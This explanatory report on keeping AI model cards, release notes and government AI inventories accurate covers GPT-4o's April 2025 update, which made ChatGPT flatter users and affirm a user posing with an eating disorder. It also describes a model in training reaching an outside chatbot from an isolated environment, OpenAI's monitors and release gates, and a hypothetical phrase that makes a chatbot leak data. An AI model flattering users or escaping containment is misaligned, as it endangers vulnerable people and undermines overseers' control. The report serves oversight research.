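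A model's mistakes can do more harm when it has new tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* records that in August 2026 the company let ChatGPT Work operate websites that a user had signed in to, and that one suggested use was filling in passport renewal forms. OpenAI seems to update a card more readily for a new product, such as its dots assistants, than for a new use of an existing one. On 9 September, it let ChatGPT's voice feature call on GPT-6 Astra and announced this in the release notes, but it did not add it to the OpenAI card's change log that month.

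The clearest example of a company maintaining a card is Anthropic's revision of the Claude Fable 5 card after it changed a safeguard concerning the development of advanced language models. The new safeguard switches to an Opus model when triggered. Anthropic updated the description, removed a footnote that no longer applied, and clarified that some concerns about the model's welfare related to the old version. Most entries in Anthropic's change logs correct what the company wrote at launch, but this revision updated a card that had been accurate until the product changed.

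A customer can also start using an unchanged model for something new. When a council lets its housing chatbot answer questions about benefits as well, the model company probably never hears about it, and nobody updates the cards.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. In its release notes, OpenAI said it had improved how the model saved memories and solved technical problems, and had made "subtle changes to the way it responds".

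Users found the changes obvious. ChatGPT had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, one user complained that ChatGPT called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts a more worrying exchange that Bloomberg reported. A user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

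On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It said in a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account on 2 May.

Part of ChatGPT's manner comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward agreement. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

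OpenAI's standard tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the company's pre-deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

A new system card published on the day of the update would therefore not have warned anyone, because OpenAI would have filled it with the same reassuring test results. The best available warning was the testers' unease, which has no obvious place in a card built around test scores.

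OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update prominently, because it expected the effects to be small, and that the release notes contained too little about what had changed. It promised to tell users about updates to ChatGPT's models, even "subtle" ones, and to explain known limitations with each announcement. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch.

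### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI kept part of its promise. Twelve days later, it opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test results. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* quotes the company explaining that system cards give results at launch, while it would update the hub periodically. The company's two pages of release notes for the following 15 months are patchier.

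| Date of change | What changed | What OpenAI told users in the release notes |
|---|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | A new version of o4-mini | Nothing until it withdrew the version, less than a week later |
| 7 June 2025 | ChatGPT's voice | Improvements and known limitations |
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Improvements only |
| 10 January 2026 | Less thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking | An explanation on 4 February |
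| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | Improvements only |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Improvements only |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Improvements, and the removal of one feature |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Improvements only |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in ChatGPT | Improvements only |

OpenAI announced most of these updates, as it had promised, but it did much worse on its other promise, to warn of problems. Its note on the voice update did this well, warning of occasional drops in audio quality and of stray sounds resembling advertisements or background music. The notes on the Instant models, which presumably far more people use, contain no such warnings.

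In the system card for the August update, OpenAI reported that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, though the company had not seen the same decline in trials with real users. In its release note the same day, it told users to expect more reliable facts and more focused answers. Most people who use ChatGPT to talk about their lives are unlikely to read a system card first.

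A reader also has to know which release notes to check. OpenAI listed the June and August updates in the ChatGPT release notes but not in the separate model release notes, even though it added an entry to the model notes on 18 August.

### What researchers have measured

Studies of model documentation mostly measure how complete it is on a particular day. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They then built an automated system to score the documentation of 50 models, at a total cost of less than $3. The system searched the web for public documents, and three language models judged by majority vote whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent.

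Companies such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, and most others scored below 60%. Among the Hugging Face cards, more than 90% described the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety tests, often superficially.

Mamirov and colleagues also state that major updates to a model rarely lead to updated documentation. This may well be true, but they did not measure it, since they collected a single snapshot and left comparisons between versions to future work. Their scoring system gives little weight to upkeep, with only three of 100 points for identifying the model's version and its relation to earlier ones. A company could score well with a thorough card for a model it had since replaced. The paper also describes its method inconsistently, referring to 23 subsections but listing 36.

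The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a Stanford project that scores how much AI developers disclose. According to Mamirov and colleagues, its May 2024 edition used information supplied directly by the developers. This can reveal facts that an outsider would not find, but it relies on the companies' cooperation and on what they say about themselves.

In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) tried to download the main documentation file of every model on Hugging Face, which had 2,305,649 models on 22 December 2025. The download took almost 18 days. They found no file for 753,881 of the models, about a third, so those models had no such file to keep up to date.

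The missing cards probably matter less than that figure suggests. Bajcsy and Keyrouz found that 8 of 24 models had no documentation in a small sample spread evenly across the whole site. In a second sample, which covered different levels of popularity but excluded models nobody had downloaded, 8 of 100 had none. Many of the undocumented models may be experiments their makers never expected anyone else to use.

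Neither of these studies shows how often anyone edits a card after uploading it. Hugging Face keeps an edit history, so a researcher could compare the dates on which each model's weights and card last changed. The researcher would also have to read the edits, because some are trivial. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' web pages, recorded a change to the page for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card on 11 August 2026, but OpenAI had only replaced a link to further reading. The last substantive change was on 24 April.

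### Why companies neglect the card

The people who know most about a model soon have another one to test. Anthropic was correcting its card for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, including a score that it changed from 70.7% to 70.6%. Opus 4.7 was in use by April, and the company published the card for Opus 4.8 on 28 May. Anthropic has not described how it assigns staff after a launch, but on this schedule, anyone who kept maintaining an old card would miss most of the work on the next one. Managers may also see little point in improving the description of a model that they will soon retire.

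OpenAI does retest some older models after updating them, because it needs their scores for comparison with a new model. It warns in its cards that these scores may differ from those published at launch because they come from the latest versions. This partly updates the record, but the results go into the new model's card. For example, a recent health score for GPT-5.5 Instant is in the August card for GPT-5.6, where someone looking for it would have little reason to check.

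The company also pays for an update while outsiders get most of the benefit. A hospital or school might choose a different model if it knew about a new weakness, but the developer gains little from disclosing one. Mamirov and colleagues suggest that companies in a hurry put documentation second, that documentation needs engineers, safety staff and communications staff who work separately, and that users cannot easily tell a good card from a bad one. These explanations are plausible, but the paper offers them as background and did not test them.

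Commercial incentives clearly matter, but they do not explain every case. If they did, companies would mostly publish updates that made them look good. OpenAI's October 2025 addendum fits that pattern because it showed a large improvement, but OpenAI used its August 2026 card to report that the new model had got worse on self-harm.

Sometimes nobody at the company knows that the card needs updating. When OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026, it also lowered the "Extended" setting by accident and took 25 days to fix the mistake. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the faults in Claude Code at first. Even a deliberate change can be hard to describe. In August 2024, OpenAI said that users tended to prefer its latest GPT-4o, but that it could not say exactly how the answers differed because measuring and explaining such differences was still a research problem.

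Organizations that build products on these models may hear about a change late or not at all. They usually connect to a model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software use another's. In March 2025, OpenAI offered its newest GPT-4o in its API as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a name it reassigned to each new version, and planned to release a dated version some weeks later. An organization that uses the "latest" name gets improvements automatically, but its product can change overnight. OpenAI's updates to the Instant models in February and May 2026 also reached the API.

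The supplier can at least read the release notes. Its customers, such as the council with the housing chatbot, may not know which company's notes to read, or that the product runs on a model whose version can change.

### How much of the time would a record be wrong?

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much the timing of corrections matters. Suppose that changes arrive at random at an average rate c, and that someone corrects the record only at reviews a time T apart. At a time t after a review, the chance that nothing has changed yet is e^(−ct). The average of this over the whole interval is (1 − e^(−cT))/(cT), which is the share of the time that the record is right. It is therefore wrong for a share of

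1 − (1 − e^(−cT))/(cT).

With one change every two months on average and a yearly review, cT, the average number of changes between reviews, is 6, and the record is wrong about 83% of the time. With a quarterly review, cT is 1.5 and the record is wrong about 48% of the time.

Now suppose someone corrects the record a fixed delay d after each change. The record is wrong at a given moment only if something changed within the last d, which has probability 1 − e^(−cd). For a delay of one week, this is about 11%.

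| Average time between changes that matter | Yearly review | Quarterly review | Correction one week after each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 92% | 68% | 21% |
| Two months | 83% | 48% | 11% |
| Eight months | 48% | 17% | 3% |

These figures are illustrative. The formula treats changes as independent and equally likely at any time, whereas companies often release several together. It counts the whole record as wrong as soon as one sentence is, and it assumes that no later change makes that sentence true again, although OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o did so within days. Those last two assumptions make records look less accurate, but the formula also makes them look more accurate by assuming that every review finds every error and that someone fixes them immediately.

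The middle row is close to the pace of GPT-4o's major updates in its first year. OpenAI's more recent pace is nearer the top row. Between 22 January and 24 June 2026, it announced five updates to Instant models without changing the models' names. But many updates leave most of a card true. If a model changes every two months and only one change in four contradicts its card, the bottom row applies.

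Correcting the record within a week of each change works far better than a quarterly review at all three rates, but only if the maintainer hears about every change. If a council cannot rely on its supplier to report changes, it could rerun its own test questions every month instead. With a change every two months, its register entry would then be wrong about 21% of the time, provided the questions happened to cover whatever had changed.

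## Why do records become vague?

Updating a record promptly helps only if the record contains something that can go out of date. Many records are so general that no change to the system would make them false, and an agency can answer every question on the form and still produce such a record.

### The Homeland Security inventory

In February 2026, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's latest AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, published on the legal website Just Security, that the public cannot use the same inventory to judge the risks and effects of particular systems. Just Security had also reviewed the department's previous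 inventory, and praised its growth from 67 uses to 158 active ones but found that it fell short in important ways.

Both findings can be right, because GAO was checking whether the information was there, while the critics were asking what a reader could learn from it. GAO was probably following up its 2023 audit, when it told the department to include "all the required information". If so, it was mainly looking for missing fields. The published summary of the Just Security article also accuses the department of failing to meet even the administration's minimal standards, which is harder to reconcile with GAO's finding. The department deleted some answers in July, after GAO's check, which may explain part of the conflict.

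The entry for Mobile Fortify, an app ICE uses to identify people from their faces and fingerprints, is complete but reveals little. The department classes the app as high-impact, so it had to say whether it monitors the app for harm to privacy and civil rights. It answered, "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." It gave no results or error rate and did not explain what "sufficient" meant, so nobody outside could show that the answer is wrong. In the copy of the entry titled *Mobile Fortify*, the department describes the app's benefit as greater "speed and efficiency", again without a number.

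Other parts of the entry are more useful. The department discloses that the app sends images and fingerprints to matching systems run by CBP, the border agency, and that ICE does not own, train, test or evaluate the models involved, even though its officers rely on the app. But Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* points out that readers have to piece together several entries to understand the whole arrangement.

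The department reveals less about ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir. In the inventory, the department writes that ICE uses ELITE to "extract accurate addresses and build usable enforcement leads". The news site 404 Media obtained the user guide, and Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* summarizes its reporting. According to that reporting, ELITE shows officers a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a score for how likely the address is to be right. It also draws on data from the Department of Health and Human Services. The inventory's description is consistent with all of this, but it would also fit a program that pulls one address at a time out of an old warrant, and most people would feel quite differently about the two programs.

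### How a new label removes the questions

Agencies have to answer the questions about safeguards only for deployed systems they class as high-impact, so an agency can make an entry much shorter by reclassifying the system. Das and colleagues matched entries from different years and found 272 systems that agencies had rated in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety. In 2025 the agencies classed 228 of them as high-impact. They no longer had to report on impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for the other 44, about one in six.

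Sixteen of the 44 systems moved to a middle category for systems that an agency presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. The agency has to justify that decision in writing. The other 28 dropped further, to "not high-impact", which requires no justification, and the agency gave none for 18 of them.

Some of these decisions were surely correct. An agency may have been too cautious in 2024, and the White House's budget office had since merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories into a single high-impact one. Agencies also moved 13 systems that had been in neither category up to high-impact. A short explanation would let readers tell a correction from an evasion. Homeland Security gave one when it downgraded a database that officers use to screen visa applicants. It wrote that the database works as an advanced search function and that its output is not a principal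 basis for any decision. Tom Bowman told FedScoop that every downgrade should come with at least a written justification.

Das and colleagues also read the justifications for the whole middle category, which had 110 entries in 2025, most of them not downgrades from the top category. Agencies supplied 109 justifications but only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries. That sentence merely repeats the official definition and miscites the budget office's memorandum, M-25-21, as "OMB-25-21".

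One of the 32 is LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for searching records about people. Justice described its outputs in the same words in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it rated the service rights-impacting and left the impact assessment question blank. In 2025 it pasted in the standard sentence, and the question no longer applied.

The Justice Department accounts for most of the repetition, however. The other agencies wrote about 68 different justifications for 77 systems. But an original justification can still fail to support the classification. The Energy Department justified classifying several systems as not high-impact by writing that the "impact has not been determined".

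The table sets three published answers beside specific ones. The specific answers are invented, including their figures, and do not describe the real systems.

| Question | Published answer | Specific answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this system not high-impact? | "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions" | Investigators use it to find old addresses. They must confirm each one elsewhere before seeking a warrant. In March we checked 200 cases and found 6 where they had not. |
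| Do you monitor it for harm? | "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." | A reviewer rechecks 500 matches a month. In August, 4 were wrong. At 10, we suspend the app. |
| Which demographic variables does it use? | "utilizes one or more of the demographic variables listed" | Age and sex. It does not use race, but it does use ZIP code, which can stand in for race. |

The specific answers take only a minute longer to type, but somebody has to pull and check 200 case files before anyone can write the first one. An official who has no results to report can still fill the box with a general assurance, and a reader won't know that nobody checked the files.

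### Do approvers remove the detail?

Every team that clears a UK register entry can ask for cuts, but none has to add detail. Suppose five teams each have a 10% chance of objecting to any given detail. Each detail then has a 0.9⁵, or about 59%, chance of surviving, so an entry that began with ten details would keep about six. Nobody is trying to hide anything here, and each team might think its cuts were minor.

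Approvers probably do make records vaguer, but a researcher would need the drafts and the approvers' comments to prove it, not just the published entries. One change in the US inventory looks like the work of a cautious editor. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs compared Nediser, a tool that drafts radiology reports, to a junior doctor whose drafts a senior radiologist reviews. In 2025 it wrote instead that the system "always requires human in the loop". A patient could learn from the first version who checks the report and what that person is qualified to do, whereas the second could describe almost any system with some human involvement. However, the tool's own staff may have made the change without any approver's involvement.

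Model cards are better evidence that the need for approval only partly explains vague records. Das and colleagues cite an analysis of 32,111 model cards in which Liang and colleagues found that the limitations and evaluation sections were among those developers filled in least often. Many uploaders on Hugging Face leave those sections thin even though nobody has to approve their cards. Das and colleagues also cite research that attributes such gaps to weak incentives, scarce resources, a lack of good faith and documentation that fits poorly into ordinary work. Weak incentives and scarce resources seem enough to explain why a hobbyist would leave the limitations section blank.

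### One answer for many systems

The Justice Department's 32 identical justifications are the clearest evidence for any of the causes. Whoever wrote the sentence was not describing Accurint or any other particular system. The department did much the same for many of its high-impact systems, answering every question about safeguards by stating that the "case owner" had relied on the department's AI governance practices.

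An office with dozens of entries to finish has good reason to reuse a standard sentence, because it saves time and the lawyers have to clear it only once. The sentence may also be accurate if the systems are alike. Das and colleagues suggest that agencies may have been assessing broad types of system instead of individual ones. They recommend that the public files mark any statement an agency has used for several entries, which would at least warn readers not to take it as a finding about one system.

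Central control would not necessarily solve this, and leaving the work to separate offices has its own problems. Two parts of the Justice Department listed PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. Anyone who read both entries would notice the conflict and could ask about it. If the department had pasted one answer into both, readers would not have seen that its offices disagreed.

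### Fear of lawsuits and headlines

People inside government often say that records are vague because agencies fear specific details will be used against them. This is plausible, since a journalist can quote a published error rate and a plaintiff's lawyer can use it in court, but neither can do much with "sufficient monitoring protocols". Nobody appears to have tested how much this fear affects the wording of entries.

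If fear were the main cause, the most controversial tools should have the vaguest entries, and admissions of possible harm should be rare. The US inventory only partly fits this pattern. ELITE is controversial and its entry is vague. But Homeland Security also wrote, about a system for assessing passengers, that "algorithmic bias may disproportionately target certain types of travelers", an admission that a fearful department would surely have left out. Homeland Security also disclosed that ICE does not test the models behind Mobile Fortify. The Justice Department used its standard sentence for every system in the middle category, regardless of press interest. Fear may well shape particular entries, but habit and workload better explain the Justice Department's answers.

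### What suppliers keep to themselves

Some details are missing because the supplier will not share them. An agency that buys a model may never learn what data the developer trained it on, and the contract may stop the agency from publishing what it does learn.

However, some of the least informative answers are about things the supplier doesn't control. One inventory question is whether an agency has trained the people who operate a high-impact system, which the agency can answer without the supplier's permission. Agencies reported that training was in place for only 18.1% of these systems. The Justice Department answered "in progress" for all of its high-impact systems, and Veterans Affairs left the answer blank for all of its own.

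Mobile Fortify is an unusual case because ICE depends on models run by CBP, which is part of the same department and has no trade secrets to protect from ICE. ICE could presumably get an error rate for its entry by asking CBP, but it may not want one.

### Forms that reward a full box

An agency can satisfy a rule that every field must have an answer without providing any information. For example, an official asked about demographic variables can write that a system uses "one or more" of the listed variables without saying which. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of required answers that agencies left blank fell from 57.6% to 34.5%. But the number of entries that named the demographic variables also fell, from 65 to 36, although the inventory had grown by more than half. Many of the new answers were general assurances, like the one in the table.

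The budget office also changed the options for this question, and Veterans Affairs stopped answering it for some systems, so vague answers did not cause all of the fall. But a count of filled boxes would have shown only an improvement.

Multiple-choice questions can make records more complete but less specific. In 2023, agencies described their AI techniques in their own words, and fewer than half of the entries included a technique. In 2025, agencies chose from a list, and 99.3% of entries included one. Systems are now easier to compare, but "classical machine learning" gives less detail than the method names some agencies gave before. The list is useful for sorting thousands of systems but of little use for finding out how one of them fails.

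Auditors can check the quality of entries as well as whether every field is filled in. In an audit of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, GAO found that the inventory did not always contain good information. It recommended a quality check for entries, and the agency agreed. When GAO examined the two cybersecurity tools in an earlier Homeland Security inventory, it found that one of them wasn't AI. The department had not been checking for such errors. Staff who expect this kind of audit have a reason to write something true and specific. If they expect auditors only to count empty cells, they just need to put something in each one.

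### Good reasons to leave things out

Sometimes an organization should not publish what it knows. If the department with the grant chatbot discovers a phrase that makes the chatbot reveal applicants' data, the department would be reckless to put the phrase in a public register before fixing the fault.

Fraud checks can be even harder to describe, because they may stop working once people know the details. Suppose the department also uses a model to choose which insulation claims to inspect, and the model concentrates on claims above £8,000. If the department publishes that figure, a dishonest installer will claim £7,900. Test results can reveal private information. If only four applicants in a district belong to a minority, a table of refusals by group might let their neighbors work out who was turned down. A supplier may also have spent years developing a training method that its competitors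 would like to copy.

These reasons can justify withholding a phrase, a threshold, a row of a table or a method, but not all the information around it. The department can keep the £8,000 figure secret and still publish how many honest applicants the model flagged last year, how long they waited for their money and how to complain. It can combine small groups before publishing its test results. A competitor would learn almost nothing about how the supplier trained the model from the department's own count of the chatbot's wrong answers, although the supplier may dislike the publicity.

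### Why a marked gap is better than a vague sentence

The UK guidance recommends publishing an entry with some fields redacted, and a reason for each redaction, rather than no entry. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports a case where entries were missing entirely. In February 2025, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security found that the department had initially left 66 uses of AI out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition. EconoTimes adds that the department had no formal justification for the omissions. Some of the 66 may have been sensitive, but the public had no list of what was left out and so could not ask about it.

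British departments may use more general wording instead of redacting a figure, which is much riskier for the reader. If the department writes "Threshold withheld, because applicants could use it to avoid inspection", an applicant knows that a threshold exists and why he can't see it. He can ask his MP about it or make a freedom of information request. If the department writes "We use a range of factors to select claims", he can't tell that it left anything out. An official who redacts the figure must also give a reason and may later have to defend it.

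Completeness scores can reward a vague answer over an openly withheld one. Das and colleagues counted even a stock sentence as an answer gained, but they put notices of withholding in a separate group that counted as neither a gain nor a loss. That was sensible in a study that did not set out to grade the answers, and they recommend that public files distinguish answers withheld by law from those an agency left blank. But if a government ranked its departments by answers gained, a department would score higher by writing "a range of factors" than by honestly redacting the answer.

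The reasons given for redactions can become boilerplate too. One notice in the US inventory is "Redacted for cybersecurity purposes", which an agency could attach to almost anything. Outsiders can't judge whether the reason is genuine without seeing the redacted text, so someone with access to the full version has to check it.

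## Which internal ownership arrangements keep records accurate?

An organization can leave its records to the teams that run the systems, give them to a central office, or make a senior official answer for them. It can also block changes to a system until someone has updated the record, or ask a separate reviewer to compare the record with the system. Many organizations combine several of these.

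No study appears to have compared the five arrangements directly, for example by counting how many entries are wrong under each. The evidence comes from case studies, companies' accounts of their own rules, patterns in published files, and research on software, which applies only by analogy.

### The team that runs the system

The people who run a system are usually the first in the organization to notice a change, and they understand it best. If they also maintain the record, nobody has to explain the change to a distant office.

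Software engineers have studied a similar question about code. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues examined the components of Windows Vista and Windows 7 at Microsoft. They counted each component's minor contributors, the developers who had made less than 5% of the changes to it. Components with more minor contributors tended to have more failures before and after release, while components in which one developer had made a large share of the changes tended to have fewer failures.

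By analogy, a register entry should be more accurate if one person who knows the chatbot writes most of it than if lawyers, press officers and managers each rewrite a few sentences. The comparison is loose, because bad code often makes a program crash and someone complains, whereas a false sentence in a register can go unnoticed for years. The finding also may not hold for all software. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc looked for the same pattern in seven open-source projects for *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (2014) and found only a weak relationship.

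Google's experience with internal documents is a closer analogy. According to *Software Engineering at Google* (Winters, Manshreck and Wright, 2020), many pages on the company's old internal wiki became obsolete because they had no real owners. Google moved important documents into the system that holds its code, where owners approve changes. Some documents carry the date of their last review, and the owner gets an email if nobody has reviewed the document for a set period, such as three months. This is Google engineers' own account, not a controlled comparison. An owner can also renew the date without rereading the document.

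Owning a record also achieves little if nobody expects the owner to do anything. Whoever uploads a model to Hugging Face controls its card, yet many models there have no card. In a larger organization, a team that documents its own system has to describe its own mistakes, and it may have moved to another project by the time the system changes.

### Six Dutch public organizations

The closest look at how public bodies divide this work comes from the Netherlands. *Defining and Implementing Algorithm Registers* (van Vliet, Schuitemaker and colleagues, 2024) reports case studies at six public organizations that were setting up registers. Van Vliet, who also worked for the Dutch police, interviewed legal advisers, project managers, product owners, policy makers and ethics advisers, according to a presentation of early results, *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet,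 2023). No single profession did all the work, though the list of interviewees doesn't show who wrote what.

The organizations had little government guidance, and they disagreed about what a register was for. Some saw it as "just an endpoint", a form to complete once the system was finished, while others saw it as a way to govern their use of AI. A project manager who sees the register as an endpoint has no reason to reopen the entry after publication.

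Van Vliet found six steps in the work. An organization makes an inventory of its algorithms, classifies their risks, and collects the documentation in an internal register. It then reviews what it can publish, publishes an entry, and maintains the entry until it retires the algorithm. During the review, staff rewrite the text for the public and consider whether anyone could use the details to game the system. This review resembles the British central team's language check and doesn't require anyone to try out the algorithm.

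Maintenance received "different levels of attention". In the same project, one of Nieuwenhuizen's interviewees on the effects of registers complained that organizations wanted a register without providing the means or commitment to maintain it, making it "a kind of token gesture". General advice on maintenance can also lack detail. Data Responsibly's *Maintain your algorithms and transparency*, part of a training playbook, tells organizations to design a plan with the people who build and use their systems, but does not say who should carry it out.

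Van Vliet and colleagues propose a reference process, a standard sequence of steps that other organizations can adapt. A companion paper, *Realizing the Accountability of Algorithms in the Public Sector* (2024), explains how the researchers built such a method. They drew each organization's process as a diagram linking every activity to the document it produces, compared the six diagrams, and merged them. The paper describes existing practices as "rarely mature", and some of the processes were only envisaged. The method is a sensible checklist, but the case studies therefore cannot show that organizations using it publish more accurate entries.

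Having staff complete an internal register before they publish anything looks especially useful, because the organization then has a fuller version to check the public one against. The Dutch competition and consumer regulator, ACM, told Digital Government that it had updated and expanded its internal register because of the national one. This fits the disciplining effect that Nieuwenhuizen described, although ACM was praising its own work on a government website.

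### A central office

Unlike a team that sees only its own entry, a central office can notice that a department has no entry for its grant chatbot, or that a column has gone blank across all entries. The office can also require common definitions and keep old versions of the records.

The Dutch national Algorithm Register provides some of these services. According to its *Release notes*, by May 2024 it was testing a web form that saved a draft with every edit to an entry, so that the organization could restore an earlier version. It also offered templates that suppliers had written for their own products. Municipalities that buy the same anonymization program can each start from the supplier's description, which saves work and probably gets the technical details right. But the supplier doesn't know what each municipality does with the program, and any mistake in the template will spread to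 every entry based on it.

Central offices are prone to errors that repeat across many systems at once. The US inventories suggest the same risk, since two agencies accounted for most of the gains and losses in answers.

A central form doesn't guarantee good answers. In a 2023 student thesis on the Dutch register, Janssen found that organizations had correctly filled in an average of only 15% of the fields that call for a particular type of data, though the register may have improved since then. Software can prevent many of these errors by rejecting a date in the wrong format or offering a list of choices, but an entry can satisfy every formatting rule and still misstate an eviction deadline.

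Someone also has to keep the form up to date. Bajcsy and Keyrouz argue that model card templates lag behind what developers need to document, and they built software to regularly compare a draft standard with the headings and words in cards on Hugging Face. This could help a central office notice new topics. However, they use "best practices" to mean common practices, and developers commonly neglect the limitations section, so a template that simply followed the majority might drop the section readers need most.

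### A senior official

A senior official can give staff time to maintain a record, make a reluctant colleague answer a question and delay a launch, while a junior project manager may be unable to do any of these. Naming one official also makes it harder for a hundred people to assume, as happened at Cruise, that somebody else has corrected the text.

The name listed as responsible has to identify a specific person. An early working definition in *Het Algoritmeregister voor Publieke Organisaties* (van Vliet and Nieuwenhuizen, 2023) included telling the public about "the entity who is responsible" for an algorithm. An entity can be an entire ministry, and naming a ministry gives no particular person a reason to worry about a wrong entry.

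The main risk is that the official signs without checking. Suppose a director is responsible for 40 systems and spends 15 minutes on each entry every quarter. She could probably manage the ten hours this takes, but she would only have time to read each entry and ask a question or two, not to test the system. Her signature would mean more if she had to state who last tested each system and when, because those are specific claims that could be shown to be false.

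There is little evidence, from the British register or elsewhere, that naming an official makes records more accurate. OpenAI has proposed a stronger form of accountability for its internal safety documents. According to Bu's Chinese-language article *OpenAI Issues Safety Guidelines for AI Training*, the senior leader in charge of a training run would answer for the written safety argument and the response to any incident, and the company would consider this in performance reviews. This could affect the leader's career, which is different from making her personally responsible in law. It should encourage her to read the document, though it might also encourage her to keep bad news out of it.

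### A release gate

A release gate blocks a new version from going into use until someone has updated the record. This gives the people who want the change a reason to finish the paperwork, and the organization does not have to rely on a reminder months later.

OpenAI has the most developed current example. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any reinforcement learning run for its most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, about how much risk a system poses. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it does not yet know how to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation and nuclear power.

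Under the proposed procedure, as Bu describes it, the training team first writes its argument. Another team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond, and then the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a research head or vice president review the argument. Each of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check whether the argument holds. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all the affected training. The company was still putting these rules into practice in September.

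In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff, and release to outsiders. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safety Measures for AI in Development* (2026, in Japanese). Before a public release, OpenAI also re-examines the alerts its monitors raised during staff use. It includes its test results in the system card.

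These gates are too new to show whether they make OpenAI's documents more accurate, but the company has shown that it will stop work when a safety assumption fails. On 20 September, a model in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot from an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its willingness to accept such a delay is encouraging, because a gate would be of little use if managers always waived it to meet a deadline.

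The stages do not cover every change that can make a system card wrong. When OpenAI edits the system prompt of a public model, the model stays in the same stage, so the edit presumably does not trigger the staged review. An organization that wanted its review to keep the public record accurate would also have to apply it to changes in settings, tools and safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires the company to write down why a model's risks are acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". A council could do the same in its register entry by stating that its test score applies only to version 3 of the model and to the current housing policies. The maintainer would then know in advance which changes require a new test.

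A manager can evade a gate by describing a large change as minor or by filling the required field with a stock sentence. Gates can also delay urgent repairs. When GPT-4o began flattering its users, OpenAI was right to restore the old version before perfecting the documentation. A sensible gate would let staff make an emergency change immediately and give them a few days to correct the record.

### A separate reviewer

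A separate reviewer tests the system and compares the results with the record. The other arrangements don't require this step, so a team, a central office and a director may all approve a sentence about the chatbot without testing the chatbot.

A reviewer can often discover that an organization has a problem by checking only a sample of its records. Suppose six of an organization's 30 register entries are wrong. If the reviewer picks five entries at random and properly tests the systems they describe, she has about a 70% chance of finding at least one wrong entry. But any particular wrong entry has only a one in six chance of being among the five, so spot checks are a poor substitute for maintenance.

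OpenAI's dissent report involves a second person, but they mainly examine an argument and may be a close colleague of the people who wrote it, so the auditors' access to evidence is an important addition. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that any OpenAI employee can also propose that the company disclose an incident, and that if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This gives someone outside the responsible team a way to raise a problem, although the group also advises on releases and might not welcome the embarrassment.

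Preparing for METR's review helped Anthropic find its fourth break-in. But METR is an outside organization, and an internal reviewer who depends on the team's managers for promotion may be easier to ignore. A team may also become careless if it expects the reviewer to catch its mistakes.

### What a program can write

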